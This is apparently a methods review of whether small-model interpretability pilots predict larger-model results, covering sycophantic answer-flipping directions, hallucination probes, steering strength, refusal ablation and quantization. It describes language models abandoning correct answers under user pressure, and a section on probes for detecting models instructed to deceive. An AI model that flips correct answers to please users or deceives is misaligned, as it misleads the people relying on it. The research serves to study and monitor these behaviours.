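Llama's results rise gradually with model size, while Qwen's jump between 3B and 7B. However, Meta derived the two smaller Llama models from the 8B model, which may partly explain the gradual rise. Qwen is the only family here whose sizes were pretrained separately. Its jump is too large to be sampling error alone, but with one training run per size, the study can't separate the effect of size from peculiarities of the 3B and 7B runs.

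More seriously, the direction may partly detect the wording of the objection. As in the earlier study, a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types of objection. A direction that detected only wording would therefore score well in any model that flips much more after one type than another. The next table counts the questions on which only one of two objection types caused a flip.

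| Model | Only the emotional appeal | Only plain doubt | Larger ÷ smaller | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | 37 | 2.5 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 35 | 1.3 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 49 | 3.3 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 33 | 3.3 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 | 35 | 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51 | 29 | 1.8 | 0.655 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 19 | 2.4 | 0.710 |

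Models with more lopsided counts tend to have higher AUROCs. The rank correlation is 0.64 across all eight models and 0.86 without the underpowered Qwen-0.5B.

The attention-head results suggest the same thing. Heads in the first layer have done little processing of the text, so their outputs shouldn't predict whether the model will capitulate. Yet 57.1% of them in Qwen-7B beat their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the model. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that part of the separation between heads reflects surface features of the prompt. The cosines between their directions for the separate objection types are positive, which is some reassurance, but the lowest in Qwen-7B is only 0.100. Computing and scoring the direction within one type of objection at a time, at both 3B and 7B, would show how much of the jump remains.

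In the earlier study, Llama-3.2-1B flipped more after an emotional appeal than after plain doubt. In the same counts, which use five wordings per type, the two objections caused about the same number of flips at 1B, so the earlier result came from the particular sentences used. The emotional appeal did cause more flips at 8B. A 1B pilot with one wording would therefore have led to a correct prediction for 8B, but only because of the sentences chosen.

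### Ablation at three sizes

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction in three models and measured the flip rate on questions they had not used to compute it.

| Model | Flip rate before | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen-7B, ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. The model withdrew its answer without giving another about as often as before (2.0% and 1.5%), so it was mostly keeping its correct answers.

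Three models are too few to establish the study's conclusion that the further a direction clears the 0.70 bar, the more likely it is to affect behaviour. The effects of ablation at Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B differ by 2.7 points, and their intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 points for that difference, so the study doesn't show that ablation works better at 7B.

The contrast with Llama-8B is firmer, because its interval excludes a reduction of 4.8 points. However, in the program that supports hooks, Llama-8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of episodes, with or without ablation, compared with under 1% in the ordinary program. The team also planned an ablation on Qwen-14B, which would have been a useful fourth case, but postponed it to stay within budget.

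### Answers lost and answers repaired

An objection can also make a model correct a wrong answer. The last column shows the flip rate among initially correct answers divided by the repair rate among initially wrong ones.

| Model | Flip rate | Repair rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
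| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

These results contradict Aamir and Bin Adil's prediction that objections would do more harm than good at every size. The ratio falls steadily with size in both families, while the AUROC in Qwen stays flat and then jumps. A pilot on Qwen-0.5B would have predicted the 7B model's flip rate to within half a point, but it would have underestimated the 7B model's repair rate by more than a factor of five.

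The repair rates are based on answers that passed one check and failed another. A question entered the study only if the model's first answer matched an accepted answer, and a language-model judge then graded that answer again. For Qwen-7B, 381 questions passed the first check and the judge accepted 345, so at most 36 answers were "initially wrong", and some of those may have been correct. When one of the researchers regraded 200 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, 14 of the 80 that the judge had marked incorrect were correct. If the judge rejects a correct answer and then accepts the same answer after the objection, the study counts this as a repair. Testing the questions that failed the first check would give a more reliable rate.

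The ratio also compares rates, so it doesn't give the number of correct answers lost for each one gained. Qwen-7B answered 345 of the 568 questions correctly. If it corrected its 223 wrong answers at the measured rate, objecting once to every answer would lose about 63 correct answers and gain about 43, so asking the model to reconsider would do net harm even with a ratio of 0.9.

### Hallucination before the answer

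Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to give a wrong answer. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained linear classifiers to predict which answers would be wrong. One set of classifiers used activations from before the first answer token, and another used activations from four tokens later. For comparison, the last column uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which is available only after the model has answered.

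| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC before the answer | AUROC four tokens later | AUROC from answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.761 |
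| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.752 |

Roy and colleagues say that models below about 400M parameters carry no usable signal and that larger ones have a signal before the answer. Their results show little effect of size. Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same AUROC before the answer, and GPT-2 Small does better than Pythia-6.9B. The comparison also mixes tools, since the team read the five smaller models with TransformerLens and the two larger ones with their own hooks.

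The study's clearest difference within a model family is a pattern that appears in the smaller model but not the larger one. In Pythia-1.4B the signal is strongest before the answer and then fades, while in Pythia-6.9B it is flat. The *p*-value for the 1.4B model is 0.012, which does not survive a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models, although the paper reports that it does. The correction requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The smaller model's pattern may therefore be due to chance, in which case the larger model has not lost anything.

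Steering against the hallucination direction corrected none of the wrong answers in any model, at any of six strengths. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with hallucination, or that their intervention at one layer and one token may have been poorly calibrated. Another possible explanation is that the models didn't know the answers. Steering a model to be more truthful can't supply a missing fact, so how often the models decline to answer would be a fairer measure of success.

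The rate of exactly 0% in every model is also suspicious, because the team repeated the test with random sampling, which should have produced some right answers by luck. The steering code or the grading may not have been working. Adding a direction with a known effect, such as refusal, would test the steering code.

### Agreement before and after a decision

A small model and a large one may process a question similarly at first but diverge by the time they choose an answer. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for this divergence in models from 1.5B to 14B parameters. They gave the models 800 reasoning problems and compared activations at the last token of each prompt using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA centres each model's activations, makes a table of the dot products between every pair of problems, and takes the cosine between the two models' tables.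 A score of 1 means the tables are identical except for scale.

They divided each model's layers at the first layer where a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity between models was 0.875 in the layers shallower than that point and 0.274 in the deeper ones. Both readings were taken before the first word of the answer.

Neither size nor family seems to explain the gap, which exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. Ten of the 91 pairs are from the same family by the paper's classification, so the gap exceeded 0.40 in at least eight of those ten, including at least four of the six pairs of Qwen2.5 models. The study doesn't report whether the gap is smaller within families or between models of similar size. Its extra run on 70B and 72B models tested a separate finding, that models are more alike on problems most of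 them get wrong.

But two of the paper's other results make the gap hard to interpret. Untrained models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so the 0.875 in the early layers may have little to do with what the models learned. The paper also reports a similarity of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. Publishing the similarity at every layer for each pair would help settle this. Until then, the gap is a reason to be cautious about using late layers in a pilot, but weak evidence that small and large models reason differently.

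### Steering that seems to strengthen or weaken with size

How researchers set the steering strength can also produce a trend with model size. Adding a vector of length 10 shifts an activation of length 40 by 25% of its length, but shifts an activation of length 80 by only 12.5%.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B towards concepts such as Paris. When they added unscaled vectors at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the concept's first token, the effect rose steadily with model size. But the added vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across the models, with no clear relation to size.

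The researchers then set the length of each added vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. They chose the layer and fraction using one set of concepts and tested them on another. They also changed the outcome measure to the log-probability of the concept relative to a control, such as Paris relative to Tokyo. Steering now worked at every model size, and the effect rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of parameters (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73).

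Wu and colleagues call the original trend a measurement artifact, but the corrected data are still consistent with a real one. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B parameters, the interval includes a total rise of up to 3.3, about two thirds of the 4.9 effect they measured at 32B.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the opposite trend. Steering changed refusal less in larger models, and they described the peak effect at *x* billion parameters as

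*y* = 0.081 + 2.4*e*^(−0.42*x*).

The change in probability is 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three falling points almost perfectly, so the close fit isn't evidence for a law. At 1B, the fitted curve predicts a change of 1.66, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1. The steering vectors were also scaled to the average length of the differences between prompts, not to the length of the activations, so the steering strengths may not be comparable across model sizes.

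Other results also differ on whether larger models do better. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), OLMo-7B gave significantly better results than OLMo-32B in 8 of 16 combinations of method and dataset, and the larger model did better in 2. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of concepts classed as steerable in Pythia rose from 5 of 23 at 160M parameters to 9 at 6.9B, levelling off after 2.8B.

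The best steering strength also varies between models of similar size. Galeone and colleagues used a strength of 15 in Gemma 2-2B, 5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. A strength copied from the pilot could therefore make steering look too weak or too disruptive in the larger model.

### A pattern that reverses in the larger model

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives the clearest example of a pattern that a 1B model has and a larger model in the same family seems to lack. Kumar trained a linear classifier on role-play scenarios in which Gemma 3 models were told to deceive, then tested it on statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs.

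| Gemma 3 model | AUROC on belief-contradicting statements |
|---|---|
| 1B | 0.797 |
| 4B | 0.854 |
| 12B | 0.433 |
| 27B | 0.222 |

A pilot on the 1B or 4B model would have suggested that one classifier can detect both kinds of deception. At 27B, the classifier ranks most honest statements as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

The AUROC of 0.222 at 27B is far from chance, which is a reason to doubt Kumar's conclusion that different kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. Reversing the scores would give 0.778, nearly the same as at 1B, so the 27B model carries information that links the two datasets, but with the opposite sign. The classifier may be using a feature such as reply length or tone, which could go with deception in role-play and with honesty in the other dataset.

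Another of Kumar's results supports this suspicion. Classifiers trained on plain replies failed when the model wrote in a new style, such as slang, and the failure was worst at 27B. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four unseen styles was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B, so the apparent effect of size came from narrow training data.

### Four causes of disagreement

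If the measurements are comparable, a pilot can still differ from the larger model for four reasons. Each has its own test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The small model lacks the ability | Measure the behaviour without reading activations | It fails the task or never shows the behaviour |
| The small model lacks a linear form of the concept | Train a small nonlinear classifier on the same activations | It beats the linear one on held-out examples |
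| The small model places the concept elsewhere | Search other layers, tokens and attention heads, correcting for the search | A direction passes at another location |
| The small model supplies too little data | Cut the larger model's data to the pilot's size many times | The larger model's direction often fails too |

Missing ability is the easiest cause to check. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that directions for factual truth changed markedly during conversations in Gemma 3 12B and 27B, but showed little reliable change in the 4B model. The paper notes that the 4B model may be worse at using the context. Poor ability could also explain why the ARC direction failed in Llama-3.2-1B, which did little better than guessing on those questions. Comparing the two models only on items that both can handle helps to distinguish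 missing ability from a missing direction.

Activations can encode a concept nonlinearly. Suppose positive examples have activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and negative ones have (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and no single direction separates the classes. A nonlinear classifier could use the product of the two coordinates, which is −1 for every positive example and 1 for every negative one. It needs its own shuffled-label null because it can fit noise more easily than a linear one. In Gemma 3 1B, Kumar's linear classifier scored 0.999 on simple instructed lies, which left almost no room for improvement by the nonlinear classifier, which scored 1.000.

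Kumar tested whether the failed transfers were due to a difference in location. He applied the original classifier at the layer that worked best for the second dataset, then retrained it there. This lowered the average AUROC by 0.048 at 12B and 0.028 at 27B, so the wrong choice of layer doesn't explain the failures. The same test works for a pilot if the researcher chooses the layer on separate examples.

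Aamir and Bin Adil could test whether a shortage of data explains the failure at 0.5B in the capitulation study by repeatedly drawing 17 of Qwen-7B's 75 matched questions and rerunning the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. If the scores were often around 0.68, the failure would not be evidence that model size matters.

Two of the four causes look unlikely for Qwen 1.5B and 3B, because both models capitulate often (31.0% and 23.7%) and yielded nearly as many matched questions as the 7B model. The attention-head search found nothing at 1.5B. At 3B, three widely scattered heads exceeded the corrected threshold, the best by only 0.006, and Aamir and Bin Adil regard these results as noise. Their search read only the last prompt token and used only linear directions, so the signal could still be at another token, such as the end of the model's first answer, or in a nonlinear form.

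## Repeating the extraction on the larger model

A researcher can attribute a difference between the pilot and the larger model to size only if the two runs are otherwise the same experiment. Some settings still have to change, because the larger model has more layers and longer activation vectors, and leaves less memory free.

| Setting | On the larger model |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Same text, in the model's own chat template |
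| Token position | Same role, such as the last prompt token |
| Baseline | Same concepts or same neutral texts |
| Scoring | Same definitions and same grader |
| Thresholds | Same preset bar; shuffled-label threshold recomputed by the same rule |
| Layer | Choose again |
| Steering strength | Choose again |
| Precision | Whatever fits in memory; then repeat the pilot at that precision |
| Batch size | Whatever fits; same in every condition |

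### Settings that stay fixed

A change in the scoring rule between model sizes can look like an effect of size. Aamir and Bin Adil compared two objections by counting the questions on which only one of them made the model flip to a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the emotional appeal did this 0.41 times as often as plain doubt. When they also counted withdrawn answers, the ratio rose to 1.47, which reverses the order but isn't statistically significant. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was below 1 under both rules (0.31 and 0.53). A researcher who counted withdrawn answers at 1.5B but not at 7B would report that the order reverses with size, although it is the same in both models when only flips to a wrong answer are counted.

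Prompts should stay the same even when some work badly. In the same study, models withdrew their answer in 0.9% of episodes with the original wordings, but in 25% to 30% with three of the new paraphrases, which had dropped the explicit request to reconsider. When the user claimed that the model's friends disagreed, for example, models replied that they had no friends. Aamir and Bin Adil kept the prompts and regraded the withdrawals to separate out these replies.

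Even when the grader stays the same, it needs to be checked at each model size. One such grader agreed with a human on 81% of 200 replies, but all 200 came from the 1B and 1.5B models.

### Choosing the layer again

Relative depth gives a starting point for the search. Armstrong and colleagues chose half depth for refusal before their transfer experiments, and it worked for every target except Qwen2.5-72B. That model refused harmless requests only when they steered after block 60 of 80, so they moved it to 0.75 depth. They left the others at 0.5, including those that also worked at 0.75. Keeping the default unless the direction fails there makes it less tempting to pick whichever layer looks best.

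Choosing a steering layer requires testing the steering itself. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a trained classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer from 0 to 25, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. A researcher who chose the layer by classifier accuracy could easily pick one of these early layers.

Testing three depths and five strengths on 64 prompts takes 960 replies, or about 46,000 tokens at 48 tokens each. The final result should then be measured on new prompts, because the original 64 were used to choose the settings.

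### Setting the steering strength

Armstrong and colleagues changed each activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *αmr*,

where *r* is the direction scaled to length 1, *m* is the median activation length at that layer on ordinary text, and *α* is the relative strength. If *m* is 50 in the pilot and 200 in the larger model, *α* = 0.4 adds a vector of length 20 in the first and 80 in the second.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a similar scale and claims that a given strength means the same thing in every model. This is true geometrically, but the effect of a given strength on behaviour differs between models. The next table gives the lowest strength at which each model's own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless requests.

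| Family | Sizes | Working strength |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 7B, 72B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 8B, 70B | 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 |

The working strength rises with model size in two families and falls in the third, so a pilot gives no rule for extrapolating it. Part of the variation comes from the coarse grid of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Two models that needed 0.39 and 0.41 would appear in the table as 0.4 and 0.8. But rounding can't explain all of the variation, because Gemma 2 27B needed at most 0.1 and Llama 8B needed more than 0.4, which is at least a fourfold difference.

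One likely reason is that activation length reflects everything the model represents at that point, much of it unrelated to the concept. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that handles both images and text. Its activations had average lengths of 244 to 391 at the chosen layers, while the difference of means between threatening and neutral scenes had a length of only 33 to 59. A strength of 1 on the activation scale would therefore add about seven times the difference between the classes. In a model where that difference was half the activation's length, the same strength would add only twice the difference. It helps to record the strength relative to both the activation length and the difference of means.

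Layers also differ in how much steering they tolerate. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activation length in a 2B model rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, where the same grid of coefficients produced incoherent text. The paper attributes this to the longer activations making each coefficient push 2.5 times as hard. If so, the push was the same fraction of the activation at both layers, and scaling by length didn't keep the effect constant.

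Adding the vector at several layers complicates the comparison further. Jeong used strengths of 0.005 to 0.05 but added the vector at every layer. If activation length stayed constant, a strength of 0.02 would total 0.56 over 28 layers and 1.6 over 80, so a setting that worked in the pilot could be too strong for a deeper model. Two models of similar depth also responded very differently. Raising the strength from 0.005 to 0.05 increased perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a language model, from 28.7 to 1,252.9 in the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B but lowered it from 47.5 to 41.4 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

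The strength therefore has to come from a sweep on the larger model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) picks the coefficient with the largest behavioural effect among those it classes as feasible, and reports it both raw and relative to activation length. The sweep needs a limit on incoherent replies, because the intended effect eventually weakens as steering gets stronger. Averaged over Armstrong and colleagues' ten refusal targets, induced refusal rose to 88% at a strength of 0.8 and fell to 74% at 1.2, where the text began to break down.

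### Changing the protocol for emotion vectors

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* tests how much changing the protocol alters the arrangement of emotions within one model. In the main method, the model runs in fp16 (16-bit numbers) and reads prewritten passages. In the alternative, it runs in either fp16 or INT8 (8-bit weights) and writes stories, and activations are taken partway through them. The table gives the rank correlations between the resulting dissimilarity matrices.

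| Runs compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in fp16 and generating in fp16 | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Generating in fp16 and generating in INT8 | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Generating in fp16 with two sets of eight smaller settings | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Reading in fp16 and generating in INT8 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

These are much lower than the correlations of 0.742 to 0.919 between different models under a single protocol. The paper attributes the result in the first row to the method, the second to precision and the third to the smaller settings, but none of the three comparisons isolates the proposed cause.

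The reading and generating runs also differ in layer, token, chat template and baseline. In Mistral, for example, the reading run used layer 13 and the generating run used layer 16. Switching between reading and generating can't change the activations by itself, because a transformer's activation at a token depends only on the tokens up to that point. If the model reads back its own story after the original prompt, it produces the same activations as when it wrote the story, apart from rounding. The difference must come from the text, the prompt before it or the other settings.

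In the second comparison, the model generated new stories in each run, and rounding can change a story's plot, so the two matrices partly reflect different plots. There were also few stories to average over. The later paper describes 50 samples per emotion from five templates, and the earlier one describes ten. In both, the model always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a template should give the same story, leaving at most about five distinct stories per emotion.

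The third comparison changes eight settings together, including the token position, the layer, the baseline and the number of samples, which drops from ten to one. A vector from one story about anger mostly reflects what happens in that story, so the drop in samples alone could explain a correlation near zero. The paper also describes one of the runs inconsistently, as INT8 in the text and as fp16 in a figure caption. The INT8 run would be identical to the one in the second row, so the second and third rows would match. The fp16 description fits the results better.

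Mistral's reading run agrees better with the INT8 generating run (0.409) than with the fp16 one (0.091), even though the INT8 run differs from the reading run in one more way. The fp16 generating run agrees poorly with every other run, and the first three rows all depend on it. A fault in that run, or an unusually noisy set of stories, would explain the pattern. Llama's results are more orderly, but the same causes are mixed together in them.

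### How much INT8 changes by itself

Studies that hold the texts constant find much smaller effects. In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), INT8 moved average activations by 2% to 3% of their length, and NF4, a 4-bit format, moved them by 7% to 11%. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) extracted directions from the same pairs of prompts at each precision. Directions from the INT8 models had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with those from the 16-bit models, and directions from the NF4 models had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990.

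A rough calculation shows how much a cosine of 0.99 would disturb an emotion matrix:

1. At a cosine of 0.99, the error is about 14% of the vector's length.
2. If the error is spread evenly over 17 directions, the effective number estimated earlier for Mistral's chat version, its typical size along any one of them is 0.14/√17, or 0.034.
3. A cosine between two emotions contains an error from each vector, so it changes by about 0.034 × √2 = 0.048.
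4. The spread of Mistral's matrix is 0.093, so the matrices before and after rounding should correlate at about 0.093/√(0.093² + 0.048²) = 0.89.

This assumes independent errors and uses a cosine from studies of other concepts. Even so, 0.89 is so far above 0.215 that INT8 rounding probably isn't the main cause of Mistral's low correlation. To measure the effect of rounding directly, a researcher could generate the stories once, save their token IDs and run the same IDs through the model at both precisions.

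### Faults that a small pilot misses

Moving to a larger model often requires a change of precision to fit the model in memory. Jeong's 12 GB graphics card couldn't hold an 8B model in fp16, which needs 16 GB for the weights alone. TransformerLens couldn't use quantized weights (weights rounded to fewer bits) on that setup, so the steering experiments stopped at 3B. Aamir and Bin Adil found that lower precision changed about one label in ten, so they kept float32, which limited them to models of about 14B.

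Armstrong and colleagues ran models up to 27B in 16-bit precision and the two largest in NF4, a 4-bit format, so both size and precision change between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The format probably isn't the only reason the 72B model needed a different depth, since Llama-3.1-70B worked at half depth in NF4 too. Running the 7B model in NF4 at all three depths would test whether the format affects which depth works.

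The best precaution is to rerun the pilot at the precision planned for the larger model. The researcher should run the same token IDs through the pilot model at both precisions, then repeat the positive control and the target test. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) compares directions by both cosine and length, which catches changes in length that cosine alone would miss. If (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), the cosine is still 1, but the length has fallen from 5 to 4.

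The larger model's unsteered behaviour also needs measuring again. In *One Vector or Many?*, NF4 quantization made IBM's Granite model 12% more toxic before any steering. A quantized pilot can't show how the larger model will respond, because models differ in their sensitivity to quantization. In *Steering Under Compression*, NF4 disturbed Llama's directions more than Gemma's.

Some faults appear only in a particular model. When Aamir and Bin Adil generated text with hooks, Llama-3.1-8B repeated itself in 13% of episodes. The usual remedy is a penalty on repeated words, but the library applied it only when sampling at random, and they always chose the most likely token. At that rate, generating 30 unsteered replies on the larger model before the main run would give a 98% chance of seeing the repetition at least once.

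Ablation can also break a large model without the damage showing in the score. When Armstrong and colleagues ablated refusal in Gemma 2 27B, every reply became repetitive. A repetitive reply contains no refusal phrase, so a phrase-matching score counts it as a success. The team excluded the model using a coherence test they added after the main run. Counting very short and repetitive replies at every model size from the start avoids a late decision about whether to exclude a model.

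A model too large for one graphics card has to be split across several. If the first 40 blocks are on one card and the last 40 on another, adding a steering vector stored on the first card at block 60 will cause an error unless the script moves the vector to the second card. Some programs instead divide each layer between the cards, and a hook on the attention heads may then receive only half of them without any error. A researcher can test for both problems by splitting the pilot model across two cards and comparing its activations and steered outputs with those from one card.

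### A staged run from 0.5B to 7B

Aamir and Bin Adil's results for three Qwen2.5 models can illustrate a staged run, although they didn't use this procedure. Every stage uses the same prompts, grader and preset AUROC threshold of 0.70.

| Model | Weights in float32 | Positive control | Matched questions | Held-out AUROC | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2 GB | 1.000 | 17 | 0.678 | Collect more data |
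| 1.5B | 6 GB | 1.000 | 61 | 0.632 | Try 7B on a limited budget |
| 7B | 28 GB | 1.000 | 75 | 0.778 | Ablate on new questions |

The code works on the 0.5B model, but 17 matched questions are too few to draw a conclusion. Those 17 came from a pool of 568, so getting 60 would take about 2,000 questions. That is feasible on such a small model, but a researcher who mainly cares about 7B could move to 1.5B instead and record the 0.5B result as inconclusive.

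The data from the 1.5B model make a strong direction unlikely at the tested position. The researcher can report that, then run only the extraction, the control and the layer search at 7B. The direction passes at 7B, a result the researcher would have missed by stopping at 1.5B. This justifies running the ablation, which takes more compute.

The same reasoning covers the other combinations:

| Code checks | Positive control | Target result | Action |
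|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Any | Any | Repair the code and discard the results |
| Pass | Fail | Any | Repair the extraction or replace an unsuitable control |
| Pass | Pass | Too few examples | Collect more data, or move up and record no verdict |
| Pass | Pass | Fail with enough data | Proceed to the next size on a limited budget |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Proceed, and test the direction causally |

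If the target passes but the control fails, the target's high score does not show that the extraction worked, since a labelling error or a difference in prompt length can also produce one. The control may also be unsuitable for the model. For example, a refusal control would not work on a base model that never refuses.

The project should stop if extraction fails on the larger model despite enough data and a passing control, or if the larger model doesn't show the behaviour at all. Counting how often the behaviour appears in the larger model's replies before extracting anything can show early on whether it occurs.

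### How much a failed pilot should lower expectations

A small calculation shows why a failed target result with a passing control shouldn't end the project. The probabilities are illustrative. Suppose the researcher starts with a 40% belief that the larger model has a usable direction. If it does, the pilot still fails 70% of the time, because small models often lack the direction. If it doesn't, the pilot fails 95% of the time. After a failed pilot, the probability that the larger model has the direction is

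(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.28/0.85 = 33%.

The failure lowers the estimate only from 40% to 33%, whereas a pass would raise it to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.03) = 80%. Broken code would make the pilot fail whether or not the direction existed, so a failure counts as evidence only if the control has passed.

Whether to continue also depends on the cost of the larger run. If a usable direction is worth five times that cost, the run is worth doing whenever the probability of finding one is above 20%, so a probability of 33% is more than enough.

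The answer depends heavily on the assumed 70%. If pilots missed only 20% of the directions that larger models have, a failure would lower the estimate to 12%, and stopping would be reasonable. There is too little evidence to settle this number. In Llama-3.2-1B, the directions for refusal, sentiment and TruthfulQA correctness worked, while those for ARC correctness and capitulation failed but passed in the 8B model. A miss rate of two in five would put the estimate at 22%, just above break-even. But five hand-picked concepts are a poor sample, and the 1B model was pruned from the 8B one, so pilots in other families may miss more.
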